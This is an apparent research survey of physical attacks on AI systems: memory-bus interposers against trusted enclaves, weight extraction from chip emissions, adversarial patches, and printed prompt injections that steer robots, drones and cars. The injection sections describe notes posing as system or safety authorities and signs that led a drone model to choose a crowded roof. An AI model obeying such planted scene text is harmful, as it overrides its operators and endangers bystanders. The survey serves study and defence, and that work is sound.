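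Chuang and colleagues also tried the attack on copies of real services. The blockchain Secret Network kept its master key inside SGX. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. They did not need to forge an attestation, so fixing the attestation process alone would not have stopped them.

### Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail undermined Nvidia's protection without reading any data from an Nvidia GPU. A user who wants to run a language model privately has to check two reports, one from the processor that controls the virtual machine and one from the GPU. According to Goodin, the GPU's report was not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker could therefore forge the Intel processor's report and present it with a genuine Nvidia report from a GPU in another computer.

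The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit for building protected applications. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook with no protection, and both still passed the Nvidia check. The researchers did not need to own a GPU to do this.

This is a serious failure of attestation, but the test didn't recover weights from a correctly protected GPU. The danger to weights is indirect, because an owner who releases them to any machine with valid reports could send them to an attacker's machine. An owner who only accepts machines on a known list would be harder to fool.

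### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both worked on the older DDR4 memory, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two interposers at $50 to $1,000.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Access to memory protected by Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP |
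| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel attestation keys, and application keys under AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap comes from the same group as TEE.fail and also builds a dictionary of ciphertexts. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, takes a more active approach. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. KU Leuven says the device used in the attack cost less than 50 euros.

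Battering RAM also shows attackers adapting. The same team had published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with updates. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the check for duplicated addresses runs when the machine starts. Battering RAM begins redirecting addresses only after that. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the researchers, no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

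Intel says an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors gives some additional protection against Battering RAM's method. The mode would probably do little against TEE.fail, because it detects altered data and TEE.fail alters nothing in memory.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks fall outside the protections they promise for their products. Intel repeats its existing position on interposers in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Nvidia was less direct. It told Goodin that physical controls, together with trust controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, and promised more details once the research was out.

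The main arguments for excluding physical attacks are cost and likelihood. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against attacks on memory would make servers significantly more expensive to own and run. Large cloud companies already guard their buildings, and their customers have more reason to worry about a remote intruder or a malicious fellow tenant than about someone with an interposer. The technology still helps against the first two. AMD also doesn't exclude all physical attacks. It says SEV-SNP can mitigate attacks on memory after the machine has stopped running, but not devices that interfere with memory during operation.

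The argument against excluding physical attacks is that many customers buy this technology because they don't trust the operator. HD Moore, a security researcher whom Goodin interviewed, was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, pointed out that a user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". On some blockchain networks, anyone could join with their own machine, so the potential attacker was also the person guarding the hardware. Even a trustworthy cloud company might receive a government order to attack its own servers.

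Companies' marketing makes the exclusion of physical attacks harder to defend. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers" and that an Anthropic post on private chats said the enclave included protection against physical attacks. He counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing or false assurances, though some, such as Meta, had added their own protections.

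The exclusion seems reasonable for a company that runs its model in a well-guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it isn't reasonable for one that sends its weights to an operator it distrusts. That operator has both the physical access and the kernel control that TEE.fail requires.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind an older AMD server chip's attestation key. Guarding the server room is therefore not enough to protect customers who rely on attestation from that type of chip.

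### Tamper resistance, detection and evidence

Three kinds of protection guard hardware against physical tampering, and certification schemes grade them in levels. Tamper resistance makes the hardware hard to open or probe. Tamper detection senses an attempt and triggers a response, such as erasing the hardware's keys. Tamper evidence leaves a mark that an inspector can find later.

An ordinary server has little of this around its memory. Its memory slots let technicians swap modules, which also makes them a convenient place for an interposer. Attestation didn't detect TEE.fail, since the compromised machine still counted as fully up to date. Goodin reports that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect the device after the attack, so someone inspecting the server a week later may find nothing unusual while the attacker keeps using the key. Seals on the case and a record of who opened it would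 help more than a single inspection, as long as whoever checks them doesn't work for the attacker.

For existing chips, the researchers propose a partial fix in software. Programs could pair every 64 bits of sensitive data with a 64-bit counter before encryption, so that blocks no longer repeat. Sensitive data would then take up twice as much memory, and developers would have to rewrite their programs.

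Most of the changes in 2026 are meant to establish who controls the machine, and don't alter the encryption. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel proposal for a standard, describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A customer can compare the identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation. TEE Anchor does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm processors, and lets any organisation vouch for its own machines. A stolen key doesn't get around this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

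Sakurai measured an overhead of around 5 milliseconds per check on Intel systems. The experiments measured the speed of working prototypes, with an emulator standing in for Arm hardware, and did not test the scheme against physical attacks. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, whether through poor management or a compromised supply chain. A customer can therefore use the scheme to confirm that a server belongs to a bank, but not that the bank's technicians are honest.

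Ownership statements can also go out of date. The Intel proposal recommends short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. If an owner sells a machine in the second year without withdrawing the statement, a customer could keep trusting the statement for another three years. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that keeps a shared list of machines and their locations, relies on costlier evidence such as visits by witnesses and tamper-evident radio tags.

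AMD has made one exception to its policy. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced mitigations for another attack that requires physical access, although AMD considers that attack out of scope. The updates, which date from November 2025 onwards, cover several generations of server processors. AMD seems willing to fix a physical weakness when it can do so in firmware, but firmware cannot fix deterministic encryption.

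### Reading a model from its emissions

An attacker may be able to work out a model's weights without touching the memory, by measuring the electromagnetic field around the chip. The current a chip draws varies slightly with the numbers it is processing, which produces small changes in the field. The attacker places a probe close to the chip and records these changes while the model runs on known inputs. They then try different values for a weight, predict how the field should vary from input to input for each value, and keep the value whose prediction best matches the recordings.

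*BarraCUDA* (2025), by Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, used this approach on Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for robots and cameras. When a network processes an image, the GPU adds up many products of weights and pixel values, and the running totals affect its emissions. The researchers used this effect to recover the weights of convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition model. The attacker needs physical control of the device and many recordings of its emissions while the model runs.

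Kurian, Dubey and colleagues attacked a different chip, Google's Edge TPU, in *TPUXtract* (2025). They recovered the network's structure, including the type and size of each layer, by comparing its emissions, one layer at a time, with those of candidate layers. They reported an accuracy of 99.91%. The attack didn't recover the weights, so a thief would gain much less than by stealing the finished model. The thief wouldn't have to guess the design but would still have to train a copy.

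Both attacks are well suited to products that people can buy, because an attacker can take a smart camera home, open it, and work on it for weeks unnoticed. Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't stop either attack, because the chip must compute with the decrypted values.

### Causing errors in the chip

Attackers can also use hardware access to change a model's behaviour. In *Practical Fault Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues fired a laser at an embedded processor as it ran part of a small neural network. They disturbed the activation functions, which determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds, and showed that such faults could make the network misclassify an input. The attack requires specialised equipment and direct access to the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than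 fault injection.

Most recent work on GPU faults uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, and reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by up to 80 percentage points. The attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim.

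An obvious defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair small errors. *GPUThor* (2026) describes Rowhammer attacks on GPUs with this protection, and *GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer to gain privileges that the attacker's program shouldn't have. Both results matter to anyone who shares a GPU with strangers, but they aren't physical-security tests in the sense used here, because the attacker only runs software and can do so remotely. Restricting physical access therefore doesn't prevent Rowhammer, although it helps a lot against laser attacks.

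### From small devices to data centres

The interposer results apply directly to the main processors in data centres, since the researchers used server chips and server memory. They apply less easily to GPU memory. On an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package or find another way in, which probably takes more skill and is more likely to destroy the chip.

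The emission results need much more caution. BarraCUDA and TPUXtract show that commercial AI chips leak information through their emissions, but neither study tested a data-centre accelerator. Data-centre accelerators presumably leak too, since they also draw varying amounts of current. However, they perform far more calculations at once, often for many users, and the emissions from those calculations overlap. They also sit under heavy cooling systems, among other machines that add noise.

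Model size also affects how long it takes to recover the weights. If an attacker needed one second per weight, a model with 5 million weights would take about 58 days, and one with 100 billion would take more than 3,000 years. These figures give an idea of how much more efficient the method would have to become. They aren't forecasts, because real attacks can work on many weights from the same recordings. Recovering a large model's structure seems more plausible than recovering its weights, because there is far less to recover.

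An attacker with physical access to a data centre would therefore probably do better to steal a signing key or copy a large model's stored weights than to measure emissions. Measuring emissions may be the better approach against a robot or camera whose maker has locked down its storage, especially if the attacker can buy one and practise on it.

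## Laboratory tests that change what the sensors receive

An attacker who can't open a robot or get near its server may still be able to put something in front of its camera. Researchers have mostly tried two kinds of object, adversarial patches and printed instructions. The work on patches is older, and its main problem was that an attacker rarely knows from what angle and distance, or in what light, the camera will see the patch.

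### Making a patch work from many views

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) explains that images altered by the standard methods often stopped fooling classifiers once the viewpoint or lighting changed. The paper introduces a method called Expectation Over Transformation, in which a computer simulates each candidate pattern under many random viewpoints and lighting conditions and looks for the pattern that works best on average.

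Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a version of this method to design a sticker that works almost anywhere in a scene. They searched for the patch *p̂* given by

*p̂* = arg max over *p* of E[log Pr(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))]

- *p* is a candidate patch, and *p̂* is the best one.
- *x* is a photograph from a training set *X*.
- *l* is a position in the photograph, drawn at random from a range *L*.
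- *t* is a change to the patch, such as a rotation or a new size, drawn at random from a range *T*.
- *A* is the operation that applies the change and pastes the patch into the photograph.
- *ŷ* is the category the attacker wants, and Pr is the probability the classifier gives it for the finished image.
- E is the average over all these random draws, and "arg max" selects the patch with the highest average.

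Using the logarithm of the probability favours patches that work consistently across views. Suppose one patch gives the target category a probability of 99% in half the views and 1% in the other half, while another gives it 50% in every view. Both average 50%, but the average natural logarithm is about −2.3 for the first patch and −0.7 for the second, so the search ranks the second higher.

To improve the patch, the computer pastes it into a batch of photographs and calculates how a small change to each of the patch's pixels would affect the score. It then adjusts the pixels and repeats this with new views. The calculation uses the model's inner workings, so the attacker needs a copy of the target model or a similar one.

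Brown's group printed a patch and put it on a table with a banana. The classifier reported a banana with 97% confidence without the patch and a toaster with 99% confidence with it. In digital tests, the patch was much more effective than a picture of a real toaster. They think this is because a classifier has to give one answer for the whole image, so it learns to pick out the most prominent item. They also tried the patch on a phone app whose model they hadn't used to design it. It had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the image, perhaps partly because they hadn't adjusted its colours for printing.

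Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 3D-printed objects and included lighting, camera noise and printer colour errors in the simulated views. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59%, while it labelled unaltered copies correctly every time. The tests showed that a physical object could fool a classifier from many angles, but two objects are too few to establish how well the method works in general.

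A pattern that must work across a wider range of views generally has to change the object's appearance more. An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be may therefore have to use something conspicuous. Brown's group doubts that being conspicuous makes an attack much easier to stop, because many systems run without a person checking each image, and someone who does notice a patch might take it for art.

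### The stop-sign experiments

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports the best-known early experiment, in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made the classifier mislabel the sign as they intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

A reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), appeared within months. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of model. A classifier typically receives an image of one sign and only has to name it, while a detector has to find signs of any size in a whole scene. A pattern designed for a classifier may therefore have no effect on a detector, so a success rate against a sign classifier doesn't show what a car would do.

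*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) raises two other objections to sign stickers: the attacker has to modify every object they want the model to misread, and people can see the changes. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which avoids both problems but requires the attacker to touch the camera. That may be much harder than reaching a road sign.

*PatchCleanser* (2021) reports that later researchers also designed patches without access to the model's inner workings. It presents a certified defence for image classifiers, which mathematically guarantees that certain patches can't change the answer. Such guarantees typically cover patches up to a stated size and are of little use against a printed instruction that the model has read correctly.

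### Twenty notes on a table

In their experiment with paper notes and coloured baskets, Samarakoon and colleagues used 20 attack notes and one harmless note that said "Have a nice day!". They photographed each note in three layouts of the table and paired each photograph with three versions of the operator's command. They tested every combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. None of the 270 trials with the harmless note produced an outcome that an attacker would want.

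The table shows how often the attack notes succeeded, with and without the defences.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model to check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all detected text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

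No robot moved, and all three models are older than the ones companies now offer, so these percentages are weak evidence about current robots.

The wording of the notes strongly affected how often they worked. Notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", failed in every trial. Notes written as if from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, but in only 6% to 13% on Qwen.

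The attack success rate rose from 19% to 32% on GPT-4o and from 21% to 41% on Gemini when the operator stated the full sorting rule instead of just naming the blue basket. Part of the increase came from notes that proposed a different sorting rule. These never worked with the simpler commands, presumably because there was no stated rule to replace.

The large number of trials makes the results look more precise than they are. The researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so ten trials on the same photograph nearly repeat a single result. Each model faced 180 distinct combinations of attack note, layout and command, and the layout had little effect. The overall success rates therefore depend heavily on which 20 notes the researchers wrote.

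Samarakoon and colleagues also asked each model to explain its plan, and ran a keyword search on the explanations for references to the note. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the explanation mentioned it, which suggests that the models weren't misreading the scene. The researchers also conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a keyword search, since a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its plan.

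The paper's account of Qwen is less convincing. It says Qwen resisted mainly because it paid little attention to text, and that Qwen complied whenever its explanation mentioned a note. Qwen does seem to have overlooked many notes, but the paper also reports that Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. That is about 345 rejections against 90 successful attacks, so Qwen complied in only about a fifth of the cases where it mentioned the note. The same calculation gives about three-quarters for GPT-4o and three-fifths for Gemini.

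### An attacker who can't practise on the target

Someone who leaves a note for a delivery robot may not have been able to test it on that robot first. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. Their attacker knows little more than the system's name, can't send it queries, and doesn't know what its users will ask.

In the PPIA method, the attacker has a language model write many candidate notes. The attacker then uses a publicly available model to find which notes remain readable on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag, in varied scenes. Another public model estimates which parts of the scene are likely to get the most attention, and the attacker puts the object there.

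In a small preliminary experiment, the researchers gave four models the name Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in an image. All four followed an instruction in the image when it was addressed to Nova, and none did when it was addressed to a different name. Keeping a robot's name private might therefore offer some protection, but two of the four also followed an instruction that used no name.

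The main experiments covered ten models in simulated streets and buildings, and six models on a real ground vehicle with a camera. Attack success rates on the vehicle ranged from 80% to 98%. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the word requested in the note, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also count. This matters less for the vehicle, because its model had to choose from a short list of driving actions.

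The attack became much less effective with distance and angle, although Ling and colleagues describe it as highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Its success rate fell from 81–99% at 1 metre to 5–36% at 5 metres, and from 67–99% when the camera faced the note directly to 3–31% at an angle of 60 degrees. They point out that a note on the vehicle's route appears larger as the vehicle approaches. This helps an attacker more when the vehicle drives slowly towards the note than when it passes at speed. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may read small or slanted text better, which could make them easier to attack from a distance.

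### Signs for drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes a better-prepared attacker, who can query the target model and knows its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). A language model proposes short phrases and receives feedback on which ones worked. A search then tries different combinations of phrases and colours. As with patches, the attacker wants one sign that works across many images, because they can't know which image the robot will use for its decision.

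In one test, GPT-4o had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for a drone's emergency landing. A sign on the crowded roof led it to choose that roof in 73% of the simulated images the researchers had used to design the sign, and in 71% of new images. When the researchers designed a separate sign for each image, the success rate rose to 84% on those images but fell to 48% on new ones.

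Both the words and the colours contributed to the landing attack's success. The attack succeeded in 26% of cases with effective phrases in plain colours, but in only 6% with poorly chosen words, even after the search had optimised the colours.

The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone landed on the clear roof in every run without a sign, but on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign. This is stronger evidence than a score on still images, because the choice determined where the simulated drone landed. However, every run used the same flight path.

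In a physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed signs that told a small robotic vehicle to go ahead even though another vehicle was blocking its way. They took photographs with the robot's camera in various positions and lighting conditions, and recorded how often the model chose to proceed.

| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
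| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

InternVL sometimes chose to proceed even when there was no sign, so the sign accounts for only part of its 42% and 54%. The researchers also removed the objects that would have held the sign in the tests without one. The experiment therefore had no equivalent of the harmless note and can't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of having another object in view.

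In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had the information needed for the right decision but gave more weight to the sign.

An attacker might also write the sign in a language that people nearby can't read. Burbano and colleagues show examples of this working in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Ling and colleagues found that English worked best on all six models they tested. On GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate fell from 98% in English to 19% in Chinese, although on GPT-4o it fell only from 95% to 88%.

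### Why a robot can't ignore all text

Masking all text worked perfectly on the sorting task because the robot didn't need to read anything. But a robot that fetches medicine has to read labels, and a car has to obey a "road closed" sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for a model's inability to tell which text in a scene it should obey. A sign that says "turn right" might guide a car around a roadblock or be part of an advertisement, or someone might have put it there to send the car off a cliff.

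One study tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text. Much of the measured evidence comes from an image-editing program, where the helpful text included copyright notices and the misleading text asked for unwanted edits. With no defence, GPT-4o followed 56% of the helpful instructions and 8% of the misleading ones. A filter that removed any instruction it found in the image reduced both figures to zero.

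A low attack success rate can mean that a model ignores helpful instructions as well as misleading ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. It would have received a perfect score on a test that used only misleading instructions, even though a robot that behaved this way might drive past a "road closed" sign.

Chang's group proposes a defence that replaces the single model call with three. The first transcribes any text in the scene, the second classifies that text as helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. In the image-editing tests, this raised the share of helpful instructions that GPT-4o followed to 99% and cut the share of misleading ones to about 1%. The defence worked less well on the small DeepSeek model, which followed only 38% of the helpful instructions. The extra calls could also make it too slow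 for driving.

The researchers also tested the defence on a robot arm. Someone asked the arm to put a toy in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. The undefended system ignored the warning, while the defended one raised an alert. In another test, a nearby artwork happened to include words that read like an instruction to stop. The undefended system refused the task, while the defended one completed it. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the defence can work on a real arm but not how reliably.

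A more basic weakness of the defence is that its second step judges whether the text makes sense in the situation but can't determine who put it there. If that step classifies the text as helpful, the planning step follows the text and disregards the user's instruction. A believable false warning could therefore give an attacker more influence over the robot than they would have without the defence. Chang and colleagues argue that the defence makes attacks harder because the attacker has to fool two separate steps. That's plausible, but testing it requires attackers who write their notes with the defence in mind.

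Requiring proof of who wrote each instruction would solve this in a home where only the residents may give orders. Burbano and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work on a public street, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. They suggest that the robot judge whether an instruction is appropriate for its surroundings and task.

A simpler rule would let text make a robot more cautious but never less. This would have prevented the landing on the crowded roof, because the sign was the only reason to consider that roof safe. However, a robot under this rule couldn't follow a detour sign, and a prankster could still stop it with a false warning. For many robots, an unnecessary stop is probably a much smaller problem than a collision.

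### Lasers, sound and direct control

Attackers can also deceive sensors other than cameras. Gong and colleagues note that robots run by large AI models inherit the older problem of sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal. To spoof LiDAR, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor so that it records points where there is no object. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to create a false obstacle just ahead of a self-driving car. The object-detection model didn't treat the false points as an obstacle until the researchers optimised their arrangement, after which the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. They used simulation to study the effect on driving decisions. Other researchers have since tested LiDAR spoofing on moving vehicles.

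Microphones can pick up commands that people can't hear. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues transmitted voice commands as ultrasound. Distortion in the microphone's circuitry recreates the original command, so the speech-recognition software receives it as normal speech. The attack worked on assistants including Siri and Alexa. An attacker may not need to hide the sound if nobody is nearby. Gong and colleagues cite work in which voice interactions led AI-controlled robots to perform unsafe actions.

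Sound can also affect motion sensors. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass that moves when the device accelerates, and sound at the right frequency can make the mass vibrate. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They could distort the readings of 75% of the models and control the readings of 65%. They used a $5 speaker to add false steps to a fitness tracker. A robot that uses an accelerometer to balance could also be at risk, depending on how loud the sound is at the sensor and whether readings from other sensors conflict with the false one.

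Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view, which reduced the robot's success rate in simulated tasks by up to 100%. This result isn't directly comparable with the success rates for printed notes, because making a robot fail is usually easier than making it do something specific. These models also may not produce a written plan, which is a problem for defences that rely on checking one.

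### From photographs to a working robot

By controlling conditions in a laboratory, researchers can identify what caused a result. Samarakoon and colleagues could replace one note with another while keeping the table, camera and command the same, so they could attribute the difference in results to the words. Researchers can also test dangerous outcomes safely. Burbano and colleagues, for example, made sure nobody was present when they collected their images of the robotic vehicle.

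The same control removes many of the attacker's difficulties. In the sorting experiment, the notes always lay just below the baskets, in full view of an overhead camera, and no employee questioned them or threw them away. An attacker in a warehouse would have to put a note where the robot's camera could see it and people would ignore it long enough for the attack to work.

Most of these tests also score one image at a time, while a working robot may see the same note in many frames. If a note succeeds in 36% of individual images, as Ling's did with GPT-4o at 5 metres, and the robot examines five independent frames, the attack would succeed about 89% of the time if the robot acted on any single frame. It would succeed about 25% of the time if at least three of the five had to agree. Real frames aren't independent, because a note unreadable in one is likely to be unreadable in the next, so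 both figures are rough, and measuring the real rate would require full runs on a complete robot.

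## Tests on vehicles and robots already on sale

Testing a car that is already on sale also tests whatever its maker has built around the vision model, including the rules for what happens when one camera frame shows a sign and the next one doesn't. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first large-scale test of this kind. They took attacks that had worked on openly available models and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

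### Thirty combinations on a parking roof

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs and shows them to the driver. The researchers tested four such cars. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one, which they call C2, recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. They prepared three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Preparing each attack on two open models gave six versions for each function, or 30 combinations of version and function.

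None of the teams behind the attacks had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On open models, the rebuilt attacks worked at least about as well as the originals. Without this comparison, an attack's failure on a car could simply have been due to a faulty reconstruction.

The researchers put up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They ran each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign in every run.

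| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. None of the attacks affected C2's speed-limit function. FTE had the highest success rate in its original paper and had reportedly fooled a car on sale, but it fooled none of these four cars. Success rates on open models were therefore a poor predictor of whether an attack would work on a particular car.

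The 6.67% figure is an average over combinations. It probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because they could rent the same model of car, try all six versions, and keep one that worked. For them, it matters more that published attacks could reliably defeat a function on one of the four cars.

Three runs per combination is also very few, since an attack that worked 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. However, none of the 30 combinations gave mixed results, which suggests that under these conditions each attack worked either nearly always or hardly ever. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

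### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues looked for reasons why so many attacks failed and found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, to distinguish it from ordinary object tracking, which typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

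Storing detected signs in memory is sensible even without attackers, since a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign that still applies. It also makes hiding a sign much harder. A single detection is enough for the car to store the sign, so the attack has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it.

Memorisation can't fully explain the results. C1, the car that didn't remember signs, resisted all six versions of the attacks, while C2 remembered signs and was still fooled. The cars' detection models presumably differ in other ways that affect their resistance, but Wang and colleagues can only guess at these because the manufacturers don't publish how their systems work.

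### Hiding a sign and inventing one

Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack fools it each time with probability *p*. If the chances are independent, the attacker's overall probability of success is

- *pⁿ* for hiding a real sign, because the attack has to work every time
- 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* for inventing a sign, because the attack has to work only once

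With *n* = 20, an attack that hides the sign from the detector 90% of the time succeeds against the car only about 12% of the time, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds about 88% of the time. To have an even chance of hiding the sign from the car, the attacker would need to hide it from the detector about 97% of the time.

Independence is a simplification here, as it was for the printed notes, because consecutive frames look much alike. If the attack always worked in either all of the frames or none, the probability would be *p* in both cases. For a real car, the probability of hiding the sign in this example is probably between 12% and 90%, a range too wide to be much use without tests on the car itself.

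The result also depends heavily on how quickly the car memorises a sign. At 25 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds. To have twenty chances in that time, it would need to memorise the sign in about 0.13 seconds. If it needed a full second, it would have fewer than three chances, and the attack with *p* = 90% would hide the sign about 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that one second was enough for the three cars that memorise signs, but they didn't establish the minimum time.

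### Rescoring earlier attacks

Earlier studies usually measured how often an attack fooled the detector in individual frames, and then averaged the results over a range of distances. Wang and colleagues call this a model-level measure. They propose two system-level measures that take memorisation into account, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for "appearing" attacks, which invent a sign:

SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)^(*n*/*k*)

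SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₖ)]^(*n*/*k*)

- *k* is the number of distance ranges in which the researchers measured the attack.
- *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the attack's success rates in those ranges.
- *n* is the number of chances to memorise the sign, equal to *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is the time it needs to memorise the sign.

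If the attack works equally well at every distance, these formulas reduce to the two simpler ones above. The researchers printed the attacks, measured them outdoors on open models, and averaged the scores over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of 0.05 to 1 second.

| Hiding attack | Known model: frame average | Known model: SysHA | Transfer to six other models: frame average | Transfer to six other models: SysHA |
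|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the model it was designed for, RP₂ hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. It would be a poor attack on a car that remembers signs, because the car would almost certainly notice the sign before reaching it. The frame average of 56.8% makes the attack look moderately good because it doesn't account for this memory.

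The new measures also change which attacks look most dangerous. SIB includes one attack that hides signs and another that invents them, making a model detect signs that aren't there. On the known model, the hiding attack's frame average was about three times that of the inventing attack, but its system-level score was only 45.1%, compared with 87.6%. The gap widened when the attacks were transferred to other models, where hiding scored 12.4% and inventing 64.2%. Some technical improvements also barely change the system-level score. One design raised the frame average for inventing a sign by 22 percentage points, but raised the system-level score only from 98.2% to 100%.

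These scores were calculated from open models, and Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. The claim that false signs are the bigger danger is therefore still mostly a prediction. It seems a good one, and someone with access to the same cars could test it in an afternoon or two.

The low speed of the tests on the parking roof kept people safe, but the formulas suggest that it probably also made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. A car travelling at 5 mph has five times as many chances to detect a sign as one travelling at 25 mph. In the earlier example, this would raise *n* from 20 to 100 and cut the probability of hiding the sign from 12% to less than 0.01%. Some of the 28 failures might have been successes at normal speeds.

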